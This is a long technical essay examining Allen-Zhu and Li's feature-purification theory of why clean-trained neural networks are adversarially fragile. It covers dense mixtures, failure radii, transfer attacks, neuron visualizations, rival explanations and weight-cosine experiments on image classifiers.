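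Allen-Zhu and Li prove a more careful version of this estimate by summing over the lucky neurons. On nearly every input at least order k of them are active, so their combined push along Mw* is at least k times the average of ℓ′·|⟨w*, z⟩|. After enough steps, the sum of ⟨w_i, Mw*⟩ over all the lucky neurons is at least of order kd/Ξ^7, where Ξ is a very small power of d that the proof uses as slack. There are about d lucky neurons, so this averages to roughly k per neuron, as in the estimate. The lemma bounds each neuron's inner product with Mw* only from below, by about −k³σ_x²/(λd²) up to the same kind of slack, so no neuron points strongly against the label direction.

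Their theorem on the features of clean training describes every neuron by

w_i = Σ_{j in N_i} α_ij·w*_j·M_j + Σ_{j not in N_i} β_ij·w*_j·M_j

Here N_i is a set of at most a constant number of directions, which depends only on the random starting weights. For some small constant c between 0 and 0.001, and from about d^1.01/η steps onwards with step size η, the theorem gives three bounds:

- Every |β_ij| is below k/d^(1−c).
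- At least Ω(d) neurons have a single direction in N_i, with α_ij above d^(−c).
- The average of β_ij, over all m neurons and d directions and with β_ij counted as zero inside N_i, lies between d^(−c)·k/d and d^c·k/d.

From this, they derive a simplified picture of a neuron after clean training:

w_i ≈ Θ(1)·M_j + Σ_{j′≠j} Θ(k/d)·w*_j′·M_j′

The sum is the dense mixture. This formula ignores the factors of d^c, includes only neurons with one main direction, and assumes that all the β_ij are positive and similar in size. The theorem caps each β_ij and fixes their average, so some neurons could have little or no mixture. It is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion that mixtures accumulate in all features. This gap matters less for the attack, which depends on the total over many neurons.

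The factor d^c must also absorb every constant in the proof. With c = 0.001, d^c exceeds 2 only when d exceeds 2^1000, so the bounds are asymptotic and give no usable numbers for a realistic network.

### Clean inputs and dense perturbations

On a clean input, a neuron's mixture v adds about (k/d)·⟨w*, z⟩ to its inner product, or about k/d, since ⟨w*, z⟩ is typically about 1. With d = 10^6 and k ≈ 145, that is 0.000145, while the main feature contributes at least 0.083 whenever it is present. About k neurons are active at once, and together their mixtures change the output by about k²/d, or 0.021, compared with a typical output size of 1.

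This small change is usually toward the correct label, because ⟨w*, z⟩ has the same sign as the label. Clean training therefore creates no pressure to remove the mixture, and even very slightly favors keeping it.

Now let an attacker add a perturbation of length τ along the label direction, against the correct label:

δ = −τ · y · Mw* / ‖Mw*‖

The mixture points almost exactly along Mw*. Its length is about (k/d)·√d = k/√d, so δ changes each neuron's inner product by about kτ/√d. A natural input of length 1 changes it by k/d, which is √d times smaller. In the example, a step along the label direction changes the mixture's contribution 1,000 times as much as a natural input of the same length does.

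The thresholds don't prevent this. They keep an inactive neuron from responding to small changes, but once a neuron is active, its output follows the whole inner product, mixture included. The mirrored design doesn't make the changes cancel either. Whether M_j is present with a positive or a negative coefficient, moving ⟨w_i, x⟩ by some amount moves the output by the same amount in the same direction. With about k neurons active, the output therefore moves by about

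k · kτ/√d = k²τ/√d

This reaches the typical size of the output, about 1, when

τ ≈ √d/k²

In the example, the mixture has length 0.145, next to a main feature of length 1. The failure radius is 1,000/145² ≈ 0.048. At this radius, the perturbation changes each of the million coefficients by about 0.000048 and each active neuron's inner product by about 0.007. That is too little to switch on an inactive neuron with a cut-off of 0.042, but it adds up to about 1 across 145 active neurons. The same perturbation would change the output of a network with pure features by only about 0.007. To fool that network, an attacker has to concentrate the perturbation on the active directions, and it needs a length of about 0.083.

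An attacker can also use both weaknesses of the clean-trained network at once by adding changes to the active directions, which reduces the required length to about 0.041.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, calculated with every hidden constant set to 1 and without the slack in the theorem. The two radii, 0.048 and 0.083, differ by less than a factor of two, so different constants could widen the gap considerably or close it.

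### Why k has to exceed about d^(1/3)

The mixture makes the network more fragile only if the radius √d/k² is smaller than the radius for pure features, 1/√k. That requires k^1.5 > √d, or k > d^(1/3). When k is smaller, the mixtures still form, but attacking the main features directly is cheaper. For d = 10^6:

| k | Length of the mixture, k/√d | Failure radius through the mixture, √d/k² | Radius for pure features, 1/√k |
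|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 145 | 0.145 | 0.048 | 0.083 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

In the last row, k equals √d, just beyond what the model allows. The mixture is then as long as the main feature, and the network is as fragile as a linear classifier. The theorem on adversarial training applies only up to k = d^0.3999, or about 250 here. So over the range where Allen-Zhu and Li can compare clean and adversarial training, the two radii in this estimate differ by at most a factor of about 4 (d^0.1 in general).

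The full theorem on clean training requires k > d^((1−c_0)/3), where c_0 is the small constant in the number of neurons, m = d^(1+c_0), but the minus sign is probably a typo for a plus. As written, the condition allows k slightly below d^(1/3), while the proof seems to need k slightly above it. In one step, the perturbation must be too short to switch neurons on or off, which means shorter than roughly 1/√k. A perturbation of length √d/k² is that short only when k exceeds d^(1/3). In another step, the total shift, of order k², must exceed a bound of order √(kd) on its random variation, which gives the same limit. The surrounding text and a later corollary also use k ≥ d^0.3334.

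For k = d^0.36, the main theorem covers every radius τ ≥ 1/k^(0.5+10c), where c is again a small constant. The perturbation along the label direction then gives a robust error of 1 − o(1), so the attacked network is wrong on almost every input. The rough estimate √d/k² equals k^(−0.61) at this exponent, slightly below the radius in the theorem. In the appendix, accuracy under attack falls to e^(−Ω(log² d)), which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d.

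An ℓ∞ attacker can use the same perturbation, which changes each input coordinate by about 1/k² (0.000048 in the example) when the dictionary directions are the input coordinates. Adversarial training makes the network robust to changes of up to about k^(−1.76) per coordinate, or 0.00016.

### Why more data, longer training and weight decay do not help

The failure holds for any training set above a certain polynomial size, including an unlimited one, and at every training step from about d^1.01/η to d^(log d)/η, an upper limit that grows faster than any power of d. Overfitting therefore can't be the cause. The push along Mw* comes from the average over the whole data distribution, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

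Weight decay doesn't remove the dense mixture, even though the mixture does little for clean accuracy, because decay shrinks the whole weight vector by a common factor. A larger λ lowers the balance points of both the main feature and the mixture, and their ratio stays near k/d. Scaling all the weights down together doesn't change which perturbations reverse the sign of the output, at least while the same neurons remain active.

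Allen-Zhu and Li point out that clean training adds the mixture even when every neuron starts as a pure feature, w_i = M_i. The mixture is zero at first, so decay has nothing to remove from it, but the push along the label direction is present from the first step. The mixture therefore grows until decay balances that push.

They also write that a robust network is a global minimizer of the clean training objective in their setting. Taken literally, this conflicts with the previous point, since the gradient is zero at an exact minimum and gradient descent would stay there. Both statements can hold if the pure network's loss is only very close to the minimum. The gradient can then be small but nonzero, which is enough for gradient descent to move away over d/η steps.

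Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the fragility to the bias of gradient descent and the sparse-coding structure of the data. Later papers prove that a similar bias arises under other data assumptions.

### Whether the mixture is a useful feature

The label direction is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful non-robust feature. The noise averages to zero, so the correlation between ⟨Mw*, x⟩ and the label is the average of |⟨w*, z⟩|, however large the noise is. A perturbation only slightly longer than 1/√d can reverse that correlation.

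The dense mixture forms both with noiseless data, where the label direction alone classifies perfectly, and under large noise, where that direction alone fails. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that a gradient step depends only on whether a small move in some direction would lower the loss now, not on whether that direction could support a good classifier. They add that the label direction correlates with the label locally even in a network that has already learned to ignore most of the noise.

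The label direction carries real information, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, but the network hardly uses it. In the example, it supplies about 2% of the output on clean inputs but accounts for most of the vulnerability.

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also has a counterpart in the model. Every input gets a random label and is shifted by 0.048 along the label direction, towards that label. The shift changes ⟨Mw*, x⟩ by 48, while the natural signal in this quantity is about 1 and the noise at σ_x = 1 is about as large. A linear classifier trained on these inputs would learn Mw*, so at this noise level it would classify about three quarters of the original test inputs correctly. A neural network might learn something else from the same data, so the parallel is only suggestive. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that adding dense mixtures directly to the training inputs would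 resemble what Ilyas and colleagues did.

### One direction for many networks

The label direction depends on the dictionary and the labels, not on a network's random starting weights. Two networks trained separately on the same data may assign different features to their neurons, but their mixtures point in the same direction. An attacker who knows this direction needs no access to either network. Allen-Zhu and Li say this shared direction explains transfer attacks, in which a perturbation computed on one network also fools another.

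The dense mixture should also allow universal perturbations, which work on many inputs at once. The attack in the theorem uses two vectors, one for each label. An attacker using a single vector for all inputs could push them all towards one class and change about half of the predictions.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found such vectors for six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and, whenever the current vector fails to fool the network on one of them, adds the smallest change that does. It then scales the result back to the allowed size. With an ℓ∞ radius of 10, where the largest pixel value in an image averages about 250, the vectors changed between 78% and 94% of predictions on new images. For one network, GoogLeNet, 500 images, fewer than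 the number of classes, were enough to find a vector that changed more than 30% of predictions. The perturbed images mostly ended up in a few dominant classes, much as one vector in the two-class model would push everything to one side.

The same vectors also worked on other architectures, where they changed between 39% and 74% of predictions. Later work found similar transfer with other methods. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) reports that perturbations made against one CIFAR-10 network caused a 61.2% error rate on another, only 5.4 points less than on the original target. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) describes vectors computed without any training images, which still changed 41% of predictions on average across five ImageNet networks. If an attacker can find a universal vector from the weights alone, the weights must contain a weakness that doesn't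 depend on particular images, and a dense mixture would be one.

However, the vectors seem to point in several different directions. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on GoogLeNet with the images in five different orders, they got five vectors, and the normalized inner product of any two was at most 0.1. They also trained another network for five more passes on images perturbed with a pool of ten universal vectors. A newly computed vector still changed 76.2% of the network's predictions, down from 93.7%, so the network remained vulnerable in many other directions.

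This is evidence against a literal reading of the theory, but it is not decisive. With 1,000 classes, there should be many label directions, one for each way of telling classes apart. In an image with more than 100,000 numbers, two random vectors would have an inner product of about 0.003, so a limit of 0.1 still allows a modest shared part.

The closest test of the prediction is in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025). They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They then optimized one perturbation to make between one and seven of the networks assign 20 images of one class to another class. The perturbation worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the networks they had not used, and optimizing it on more networks didn't seem to help. This is what we would expect if all ten networks shared a weakness. But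 the experiment covered only one pair of classes, with ℓ∞ radii from 0.25 to 1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, even the smallest radius is about eight times the usual 8/255, and perturbations that large can add visible parts of the target class to an image.

Gupta and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require a dense mixture. If two networks compute the same function, any change to the input affects both equally, even if their internal representations differ. Networks trained on similar data learn similar functions, so attacks on the input should often transfer. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) summarizes an older account, in which networks behave much like linear classifiers and adversarial perturbations align with their weights. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), others attribute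 universal perturbations to directions along which the decision boundary curves sharply near many inputs. Transfer alone can't distinguish these explanations from feature purification. The dense mixture adds an account of where the shared weakness comes from and how large it should be.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves an asymmetry that fits the size estimate. Certain adversarial directions for two-layer ReLU networks also work on linear classifiers, but those for linear classifiers need not work on the networks. In the numerical example, a perturbation of 0.048 along the label direction defeats both kinds of model. A perturbation of 0.003 is enough to defeat the linear classifier on almost every input, but would move the clean-trained network's output by only about 0.06.

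Some recent comparisons are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures how similar classifiers are in their sensitivity to attack. The similarity was near zero between networks without adversarial training and consistently positive between networks with it, and attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 architectures, also reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer much better than those made on clean-trained ones.

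Allen-Zhu and Li's model is consistent with strong transfer between robust networks. In the model, removing the mixtures leaves an attacker with the active dictionary directions, which also come from the data and are the same for every network. The model does not easily explain the near-zero similarity between clean-trained networks, because their shared mixtures should make them sensitive in much the same way. Real networks may have a shared direction that is hidden in single-image attacks by larger weaknesses specific to each network. Optimizing one perturbation over many images could average out those weaknesses, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer comparatively well, but none of these experiments tests that.

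Under the theory, architecture should also have little effect on transfer, because the label direction comes from the data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends heavily on the particular pair of networks. A shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for another.

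## What the visualized filters show

If a neuron contains a dense mixture, a picture of it should show a recognizable pattern overlaid with something meaningless. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared neurons after clean training with those after adversarial training.

### How to picture a neuron

A filter's weights can be displayed directly as an image only in the first layer. In AlexNet, each first-layer filter has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 weights, which form a small colour image. In ResNet-34, a deeper convolutional network, the first-layer filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, too few to show much of a pattern. In deeper layers, the weights apply to the outputs of other neurons, so they don't correspond to colours.

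To visualize a deeper neuron, Allen-Zhu and Li search for an image that excites it. They start from a random 32-by-32-pixel image and, at each of 2,000 steps, add the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels. A decay term pulls the image towards plain grey, or towards black in their car example.

The procedure is easiest to follow for a neuron that responds linearly, with weight vector w. If g is the plain background, η the step size and λ the strength of the pull, each step is

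x ← x + η · [w − λ·(x − g)]

The image converges to g + w/λ from any starting noise. This limit is a picture of the neuron's own weights w on a plain background g. If each step closes 1% of the remaining gap, about two billionths of the starting noise is left after 2,000 steps. In a deep network, the gradient also passes through every earlier layer, so the image depends on those layers' weights too.

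*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits Erhan and colleagues with proposing this kind of search in 2009. On clean-trained networks, the search produces meaningless textures even slightly beyond the first layer, so researchers usually add constraints. Some penalize fine-grained noise, some require the image to keep exciting the neuron after small shifts, and some limit the search to the outputs of a model of natural images. Allen-Zhu and Li use none of these, so any natural structure in their pictures must come from the network.

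### The pictures

AlexNet's first-layer filters look cleaner after adversarial training, and Allen-Zhu and Li present them as their first illustration of purification. The best-known example from a deeper layer is a set of ResNet neurons whose visualizations they label "car + mixtures" after clean training and "pure car" after adversarial training. In layers 15, 25 and 29 of ResNet-34, the visualizations of clean-trained neurons have little visible meaning, while those from a robust network look much closer to real images.

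A deep neuron's picture could become clearer just because the layers below it improved. To rule this out, Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the earlier layers at robust weights and trained only the visualized layer and those above it, first cleanly and then adversarially. They did this for nine layers between the 9th and the 29th, and the pictures still became clearer after adversarial training. Adversarial training started from the clean-trained weights, so each pair of pictures shows the same neuron before and after it, whereas two separately trained networks would have no matching neurons to compare.

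The effect appeared with four attacks, and stronger attacks made the pictures of the 27th layer clearer. Two used PGD with ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255. The other two used ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1 and also added Gaussian noise to the images. Most of the published pictures come from the stronger ℓ2 attack, so the noise could have contributed to them, but the effect also appeared with the ℓ∞ attacks, which added no such noise.

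However, these networks differ by more than their dense mixtures. Adversarial training hardly affects clean accuracy in the theorem, but it reduced ResNet-34's clean accuracy from 93.9% to between 64.3% and 82.3%, depending on the attack. Training against the strongest attack must have removed or weakened some features that helped with ordinary images, which may also change how the remaining neurons look.

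The perturbations also changed. Against the clean-trained ResNet-34 they looked like random noise, and against the adversarially trained one they contained shapes that resemble image content. The two-layer model predicts a larger change in the perturbations than in the neurons. An attack follows the gradient of the output, which in the two-layer network is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. In the running example, the main features of 145 active neurons point in 145 different directions and add up to a length of √145 ≈ 12. Their mixtures all point along the label direction and add up to 145 × 0.145 ≈ 21. The label direction therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gradient's squared length, although the mixture makes up only 2% of each neuron's squared length. Once the mixtures are gone, an attacker has to use the directions already active in the image.

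Allen-Zhu and Li tested this impression by rescaling the perturbations to roughly the mean and spread of real images, then using Lasso to rebuild them as sparse sums of a robust network's filters. For AlexNet, ResNet-16 and ResNet-34, perturbations against the clean-trained network were denser than those against the robust one. The choice of filters favours this result, because a perturbation against the robust network follows a gradient that is itself a weighted sum of that network's filters. They confirmed that perturbations against the clean-trained network lie almost entirely within the span of the same filters, so the reconstruction is possible, but the comparison is still uneven. Repeating it with the clean-trained network's filters would show how much of the gap depends on the choice.

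### From a clear picture to a missing mixture

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the simple search works on robust networks because the mixtures are visually meaningless, so removing them brings the pictures closer to human concepts. The pictures are consistent with their theory, but it is harder to tell whether a clearer picture shows that a mixture has been removed.

The mixture could plausibly be large enough to see in AlexNet's first-layer filters, where each patch has 363 dimensions. With k = 10, about the most that the theorem on adversarial training would allow at that size, the mixture has length 10/√363 ≈ 0.52 next to a main feature of length 1. That is over a fifth of the neuron's squared length, enough to make a filter look dirty. A share of 2%, the figure for a million dimensions, would be hard to see. The theorem's hidden constants make the AlexNet estimate a rough guess at best.

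The theory explains the texture of the visualized filters less well. Its mixture points roughly along the average of the inputs, weighted by their labels. For photographs, the average of one class minus the average of another is a soft blur, but the visualized filters and perturbations from clean-trained networks are full of fine grain. This mismatch doesn't arise in the theory's data model because every direction has the same average strength, up to a constant factor, while photographs vary far more in broad shapes than in fine detail. So either the mixtures in real networks are composed differently from those in the proofs, or much of the visible grain comes from somewhere else.

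Microsoft Research treats the noise-like look of the perturbations as visual evidence that they are dense, but density depends on the dictionary, and nobody knows the right dictionary for photographs. A single dictionary element with a very fine pattern would look like noise, and a dense sum of broad shapes would look smooth. The "car" label on the ResNet pictures has a similar problem. CIFAR-10 has no known M_car to measure against, so the label depends on a person deciding that a 32 by 32 picture resembles a car. The figures also show only a few of the neurons in each layer, and a clear picture of what excites a neuron most shows little about the weaker inputs that also affect it.

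Pictures can become clearer while the weights stay the same. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes a method that removes noise from the gradient without retraining, by averaging it over perturbed copies of an image. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly concede in a footnote that their clear pictures should not be surprising, because small random shifts already help with clean-trained networks. This supports their case in one way, since it suggests that the recognizable feature was already there after clean training, but it also means that a picture's clarity depends on the method as well as the neuron.

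Noise in a gradient also doesn't have to affect a network's predictions. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the input to every class score changes the gradient of each score but not the predicted probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. A grainy picture of a class score may therefore show something that cancels out in the prediction. The same could be true of pictures of hidden neurons.

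Even for two-layer networks, the theorem on adversarial training covers many attacks, including poor ones that a network could resist without losing its whole mixture, so Allen-Zhu and Li say they cannot characterize the final weights exactly. They conclude that with a good attack such as FGM, the mixture must disappear "at least in terms of functionality".

### Other explanations of the same pictures

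Several groups had noticed that robust networks give clear pictures when their features are visualized, and they explain it differently. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial training as a prior on which features a network learns. People don't notice small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them should learn features closer to the ones people use.

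The experiments examined the last layer before the output in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on a reduced version of it. Maximizing one component of that layer in the robust network produced the same recognizable concept from many starting images, including random noise. That concept also appeared in the test images that activated the component most. In the standard network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained hard-to-recognize patterns.

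One observation by Engstrom and colleagues fits poorly with feature purification. If a clean-trained neuron is mostly a car feature with a little noise added, suppressing the noise while generating the image should reveal the car. They report that constraints that suppress noise only modestly improve images from the standard network's last hidden layer, and that its features remain scarcely recognizable. This suggests that adversarial training changes more than a small part of each feature, at least near the output. Allen-Zhu and Li's footnote describes the same techniques more favourably, and the disagreement may depend on which layer one looks at.

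They also found that adversarial training at a small radius changed the network's behaviour far outside that radius, and on images from classes absent from its training data. A change in which features the network relies on would explain this, but so would removing a mixture from the weights, since the network uses the same weights for every input.

Adversarial training isn't necessary for the effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. They took a ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise, smoothed it using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel value, and changed photographs within an ℓ2 distance of 40 to raise the score of another class. The results resembled that class, as they do for adversarially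 trained networks, though the paper left the cause open. More noise tended to produce a single coherent object, while less noise scattered parts of the object over the image.

The strength of the noise may explain why this result appears to conflict with the theory. In the theory, clean training builds up mixtures even on inputs with a lot of Gaussian noise, and averaging wouldn't remove them from the picture because the mixtures of all the active neurons point the same way. But the noise in the running example has a component of only about 0.001 along the label direction, far below the 0.048 at which the network fails. The noise in Kaur and colleagues' experiment has a typical component of 0.5 along every direction, and on CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li's clean-trained network had already lost all its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Noise that strong may well penalize a mixture much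 as an attack does. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and measuring the mixtures in noise-trained networks would be more informative than looking at more pictures.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface gives another natural image, while moving off it gives an image that never occurs. A small change u alters the output by about ⟨∇f, u⟩, where ∇f is the gradient. If u is random noise, the share of the squared change in output that comes from off-surface noise therefore equals the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length. A network whose output depends little on off-surface changes must have gradients that point mostly along the surface, and these look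 natural.

They argue that robust training has this effect because sensitivity along the surface helps the network fit its data and sensitivity off the surface does not, so a penalty on all sensitivity removes the off-surface kind first. They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, estimating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. As they strengthened any of three methods (adversarial training, smoothing or a direct penalty on the gradient), sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant at first. Instead of judging the network's gradients by eye, they also measured how similar they were to those of a diffusion model, a generator trained on natural images. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell along with accuracy once training suppressed sensitivity along the surface as well.

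The sparse-coding model is close to a special case of this account. Near a given input, natural changes alter the strengths of the k active directions. Only a fraction k/d of the mixture's squared length, 0.0145% in the running example, lies along those directions. The remainder points along absent directions and so off the surface. Purification removes this off-surface part and keeps the rest, which is what Srinivas and colleagues measured at moderate robustness. They acknowledge that they can't rigorously explain why robust training removes off-surface sensitivity. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes two-layer networks robust on sparse-coding data. They also claim that the off-surface part is a mixture shared by many neurons, which the more general account doesn't require.

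*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives a recent version of the surface account, in which robust training suppresses high-frequency and adversarial directions. Natural-looking gradients also seem to contribute to robustness as well as result from it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients and found that the classifiers became considerably more robust. This result makes it unlikely that clear pictures are only a side effect of adversarial training, but all the accounts so far would predict it.

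Removing a small mixture would not obviously explain some newer findings. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) compares standard and PGD-trained networks in an architecture that makes it easy to trace which neurons are active. In the PGD-trained networks, different classes activated non-overlapping sets of neurons. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the mixture is too weak to switch neurons on or off for natural inputs, so removing it should leave those sets largely unchanged.

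In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the clearest evidence against generalizing from a few good pictures. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The images from a network with 43% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 were all unrecognizable. At 71%, horses, dogs and deer were recognizable, but most other classes were not. Allen-Zhu and Li's network had 45.7% robust accuracy at the same radius, against a weaker attack.

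The two methods differ in ways that could explain part of this. Salvatore and colleagues stop as soon as the network is confident and don't push the image towards a plain background, so starting noise can survive in every direction the network ignores. They also maximize the probability of a class, and a hidden neuron may be simpler to picture. Their own explanation is that the images a network confidently assigns to a class vary in far too many dimensions. By one measure, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, while natural images of a class varied in about 10. Recognizable images appeared only for classes where this number was low. Purification doesn't predict the drop between standard and robust networks, since a purified network would still accept small changes along all the absent directions.

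| Account | Why robust networks give clear pictures | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature purification | Training removes a small dense mixture from each neuron | The removed parts point in the same few directions in many neurons |
| Robustness as a prior, Engstrom and colleagues | Training favours features that people also use | The choice of allowed perturbations changes which features a network learns |
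| Off-manifold robustness, Srinivas and colleagues | Training removes sensitivity to unnatural changes | Other robust training methods work too, and excessive robustness spoils the pictures |
| Excess dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues | The network accepts fewer unnatural images as members of a class | Clarity varies between classes according to dimension |

Only the first account implies that the removed parts should be nearly alike across neurons. One could test this by subtracting each AlexNet filter's weights after adversarial training from its weights before. Ten classes can differ on average in at most nine independent directions, so the filter differences should lie mostly in about nine directions out of 363. If each filter had instead lost its own pattern, the cleaner pictures would favour the other explanations. A more demanding test would be to remove the shared directions by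 hand from a clean-trained network and check whether the pictures and the robust accuracy improved together.

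## Measuring purification in the weights of trained networks

Pictures of neurons give little idea of how much of each feature adversarial training changed. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also compare the weights directly, using the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors u and v:

θ(u, v) = |⟨u, v⟩| / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, which is appropriate because rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't change which input direction it responds to most.

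Each neuron has three weight vectors to compare: its random starting weights w_i⁽⁰⁾, its weights w_i after clean training, and its weights w_i′ after adversarial training that continues from w_i. The principle makes three predictions, each for most neurons or most pairs of neurons:

- θ(w_i⁽⁰⁾, w_i) and θ(w_i⁽⁰⁾, w_i′) are at most about 0.2, so both kinds of training move the neuron far from its random start.
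- θ(w_i, w_i′) is at least about 0.8, so adversarial training keeps most of what clean training learned.
- θ(w_i, w_j) is at most about 0.2 for two different neurons i and j.

A high cosine between w_i and w_i′ would mean little on its own, because it would also appear if the weights had hardly moved from their starting values, as in the neural tangent kernel regime, or if all the neurons had learned similar features. The two upper limits of 0.2 rule out both cases.

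In the theorem for two-layer networks, the small cosines go to 0 and the large one goes to 1 as the input dimension grows. The running example, with a million dimensions and k ≈ 145, gives an idea of the sizes:

| Weight vectors compared | Predicted θ | θ in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky neuron's random start and its clean-trained weights | at most about 0.2 | about 0.005 |
| Clean-trained weights and the same neuron without its mixture | at least about 0.8 | about 0.99 |
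| Two different neurons after clean training | at most about 0.2 | about 0.02 |

Real filters have far fewer dimensions, with most of those in a standard ResNet-34 having 576 to 4,608 weights. At the largest k covered by the theorem on adversarial training, the mixture would be about half as long as the main feature, and removing it would give a θ of roughly 0.9. This estimate sets all hidden constants to 1, but it suggests that 0.8 is a sensible threshold for a network of this size.

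The threshold is also loose. With θ at 0.8, adversarial training can remove a part three quarters as long as the part it leaves, or 36% of the neuron's squared length. The limit of 0.2 is easy to meet, since two random vectors with 576 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The prediction about clean and adversarial weights is therefore harder to meet, because unrelated vectors of this size would practically never reach 0.8.

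Even a very high θ doesn't show that adversarial training has removed a dense mixture. In the running example, the clean-trained neuron and the pure one have a cosine of 0.99, although a network of clean-trained neurons fails at a smaller radius than a network of pure ones. Adding random noise of length 0.145 to a pure neuron would also give a cosine of 0.99 without removing anything. The cosine measures how much of a feature survived, but the case for purification also depends on what was removed.

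### The experiment with frozen lower layers

Weights are easy to compare in a two-layer network, where every hidden neuron receives the raw input. In a deeper network, a neuron's weights apply to the outputs of the layer below, so their meaning changes whenever that layer changes. If the neurons in the layer below were reordered, the weights of a neuron above would have to be reordered to match, and θ could fall almost to zero even though the neuron still detects the same thing.

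Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem by holding the lower layers fixed, the same precaution they took with the visualizations. For a chosen layer of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the experiment has three stages:

1. Train the whole network adversarially, and freeze the layers below the chosen one at the resulting robust weights.
2. Give the chosen layer and everything above it new random weights, and train them on clean images.
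3. Continue from there with adversarial training, still leaving the lower layers frozen.

The random weights at the start of the second stage are w_i⁽⁰⁾, the weights at its end are w_i, and the weights at the end of the third stage are w_i′. All three apply to the same inputs from the layers below, so their cosines are comparable.

Allen-Zhu and Li present the measured cosines as evidence that the principle extends from their two-layer theorem to deep networks. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to settle which attack to use, because the results chart's caption gives ℓ2(1, 0.5) while the description of the experiment gives ℓ2(1, 0.25). The radius is the same in both, but the second number, which sets the strength of the added Gaussian noise, differs. This could affect how far the weights move, though it seems unlikely to determine whether a cosine is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

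In the second stage, the network kept its robust lower layers and only the upper layers were trained on clean images, yet its robust accuracy was still 0%. Robust features in the early layers evidently don't protect later layers trained on clean images.

This fits the theory well if the same process happens at every level. Under clean training, each layer would add its own mixture of the features below it, even when those features are pure. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Microsoft Research's *Newly discovered principle reveals how adversarial training can perform robust deep learning* (2020) mentions "hierarchical feature purification" in deeper networks as something the researchers would like to prove.

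However, the result doesn't show that a dense mixture is the cause. Robust lower layers reduce the effect of a perturbation without removing it, and upper layers trained only for accuracy may amplify what remains. A mixture could cause this amplification, but so could large weights or reliance on a weak but real signal that adversarial training would have trained the upper layers to ignore.

Other researchers have observed that a network adapted to a new task can inherit robustness from an adversarially pre-trained network. This is consistent with the 0% result because the amount of retraining matters. Replacing only the final output layer leaves every hidden feature unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li retrained whole layers of hidden features from random weights, which allowed clean training to build new features with new flaws.

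### Why the early stop matters

The main weakness of the cosine measurements is in the third stage, which Allen-Zhu and Li stop once the network's accuracy catches up with that of the robust network from the first stage. They explain in a footnote that longer training may change the neurons or make them swap roles.

Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so a short run tends to end near where it started. The cosine between w_i and w_i′ may therefore be high partly because the run was short. A useful control would be to continue with clean training instead, for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, and measure θ again. If the cosine fell just as far, the movement during adversarial training would be weak evidence of purification.

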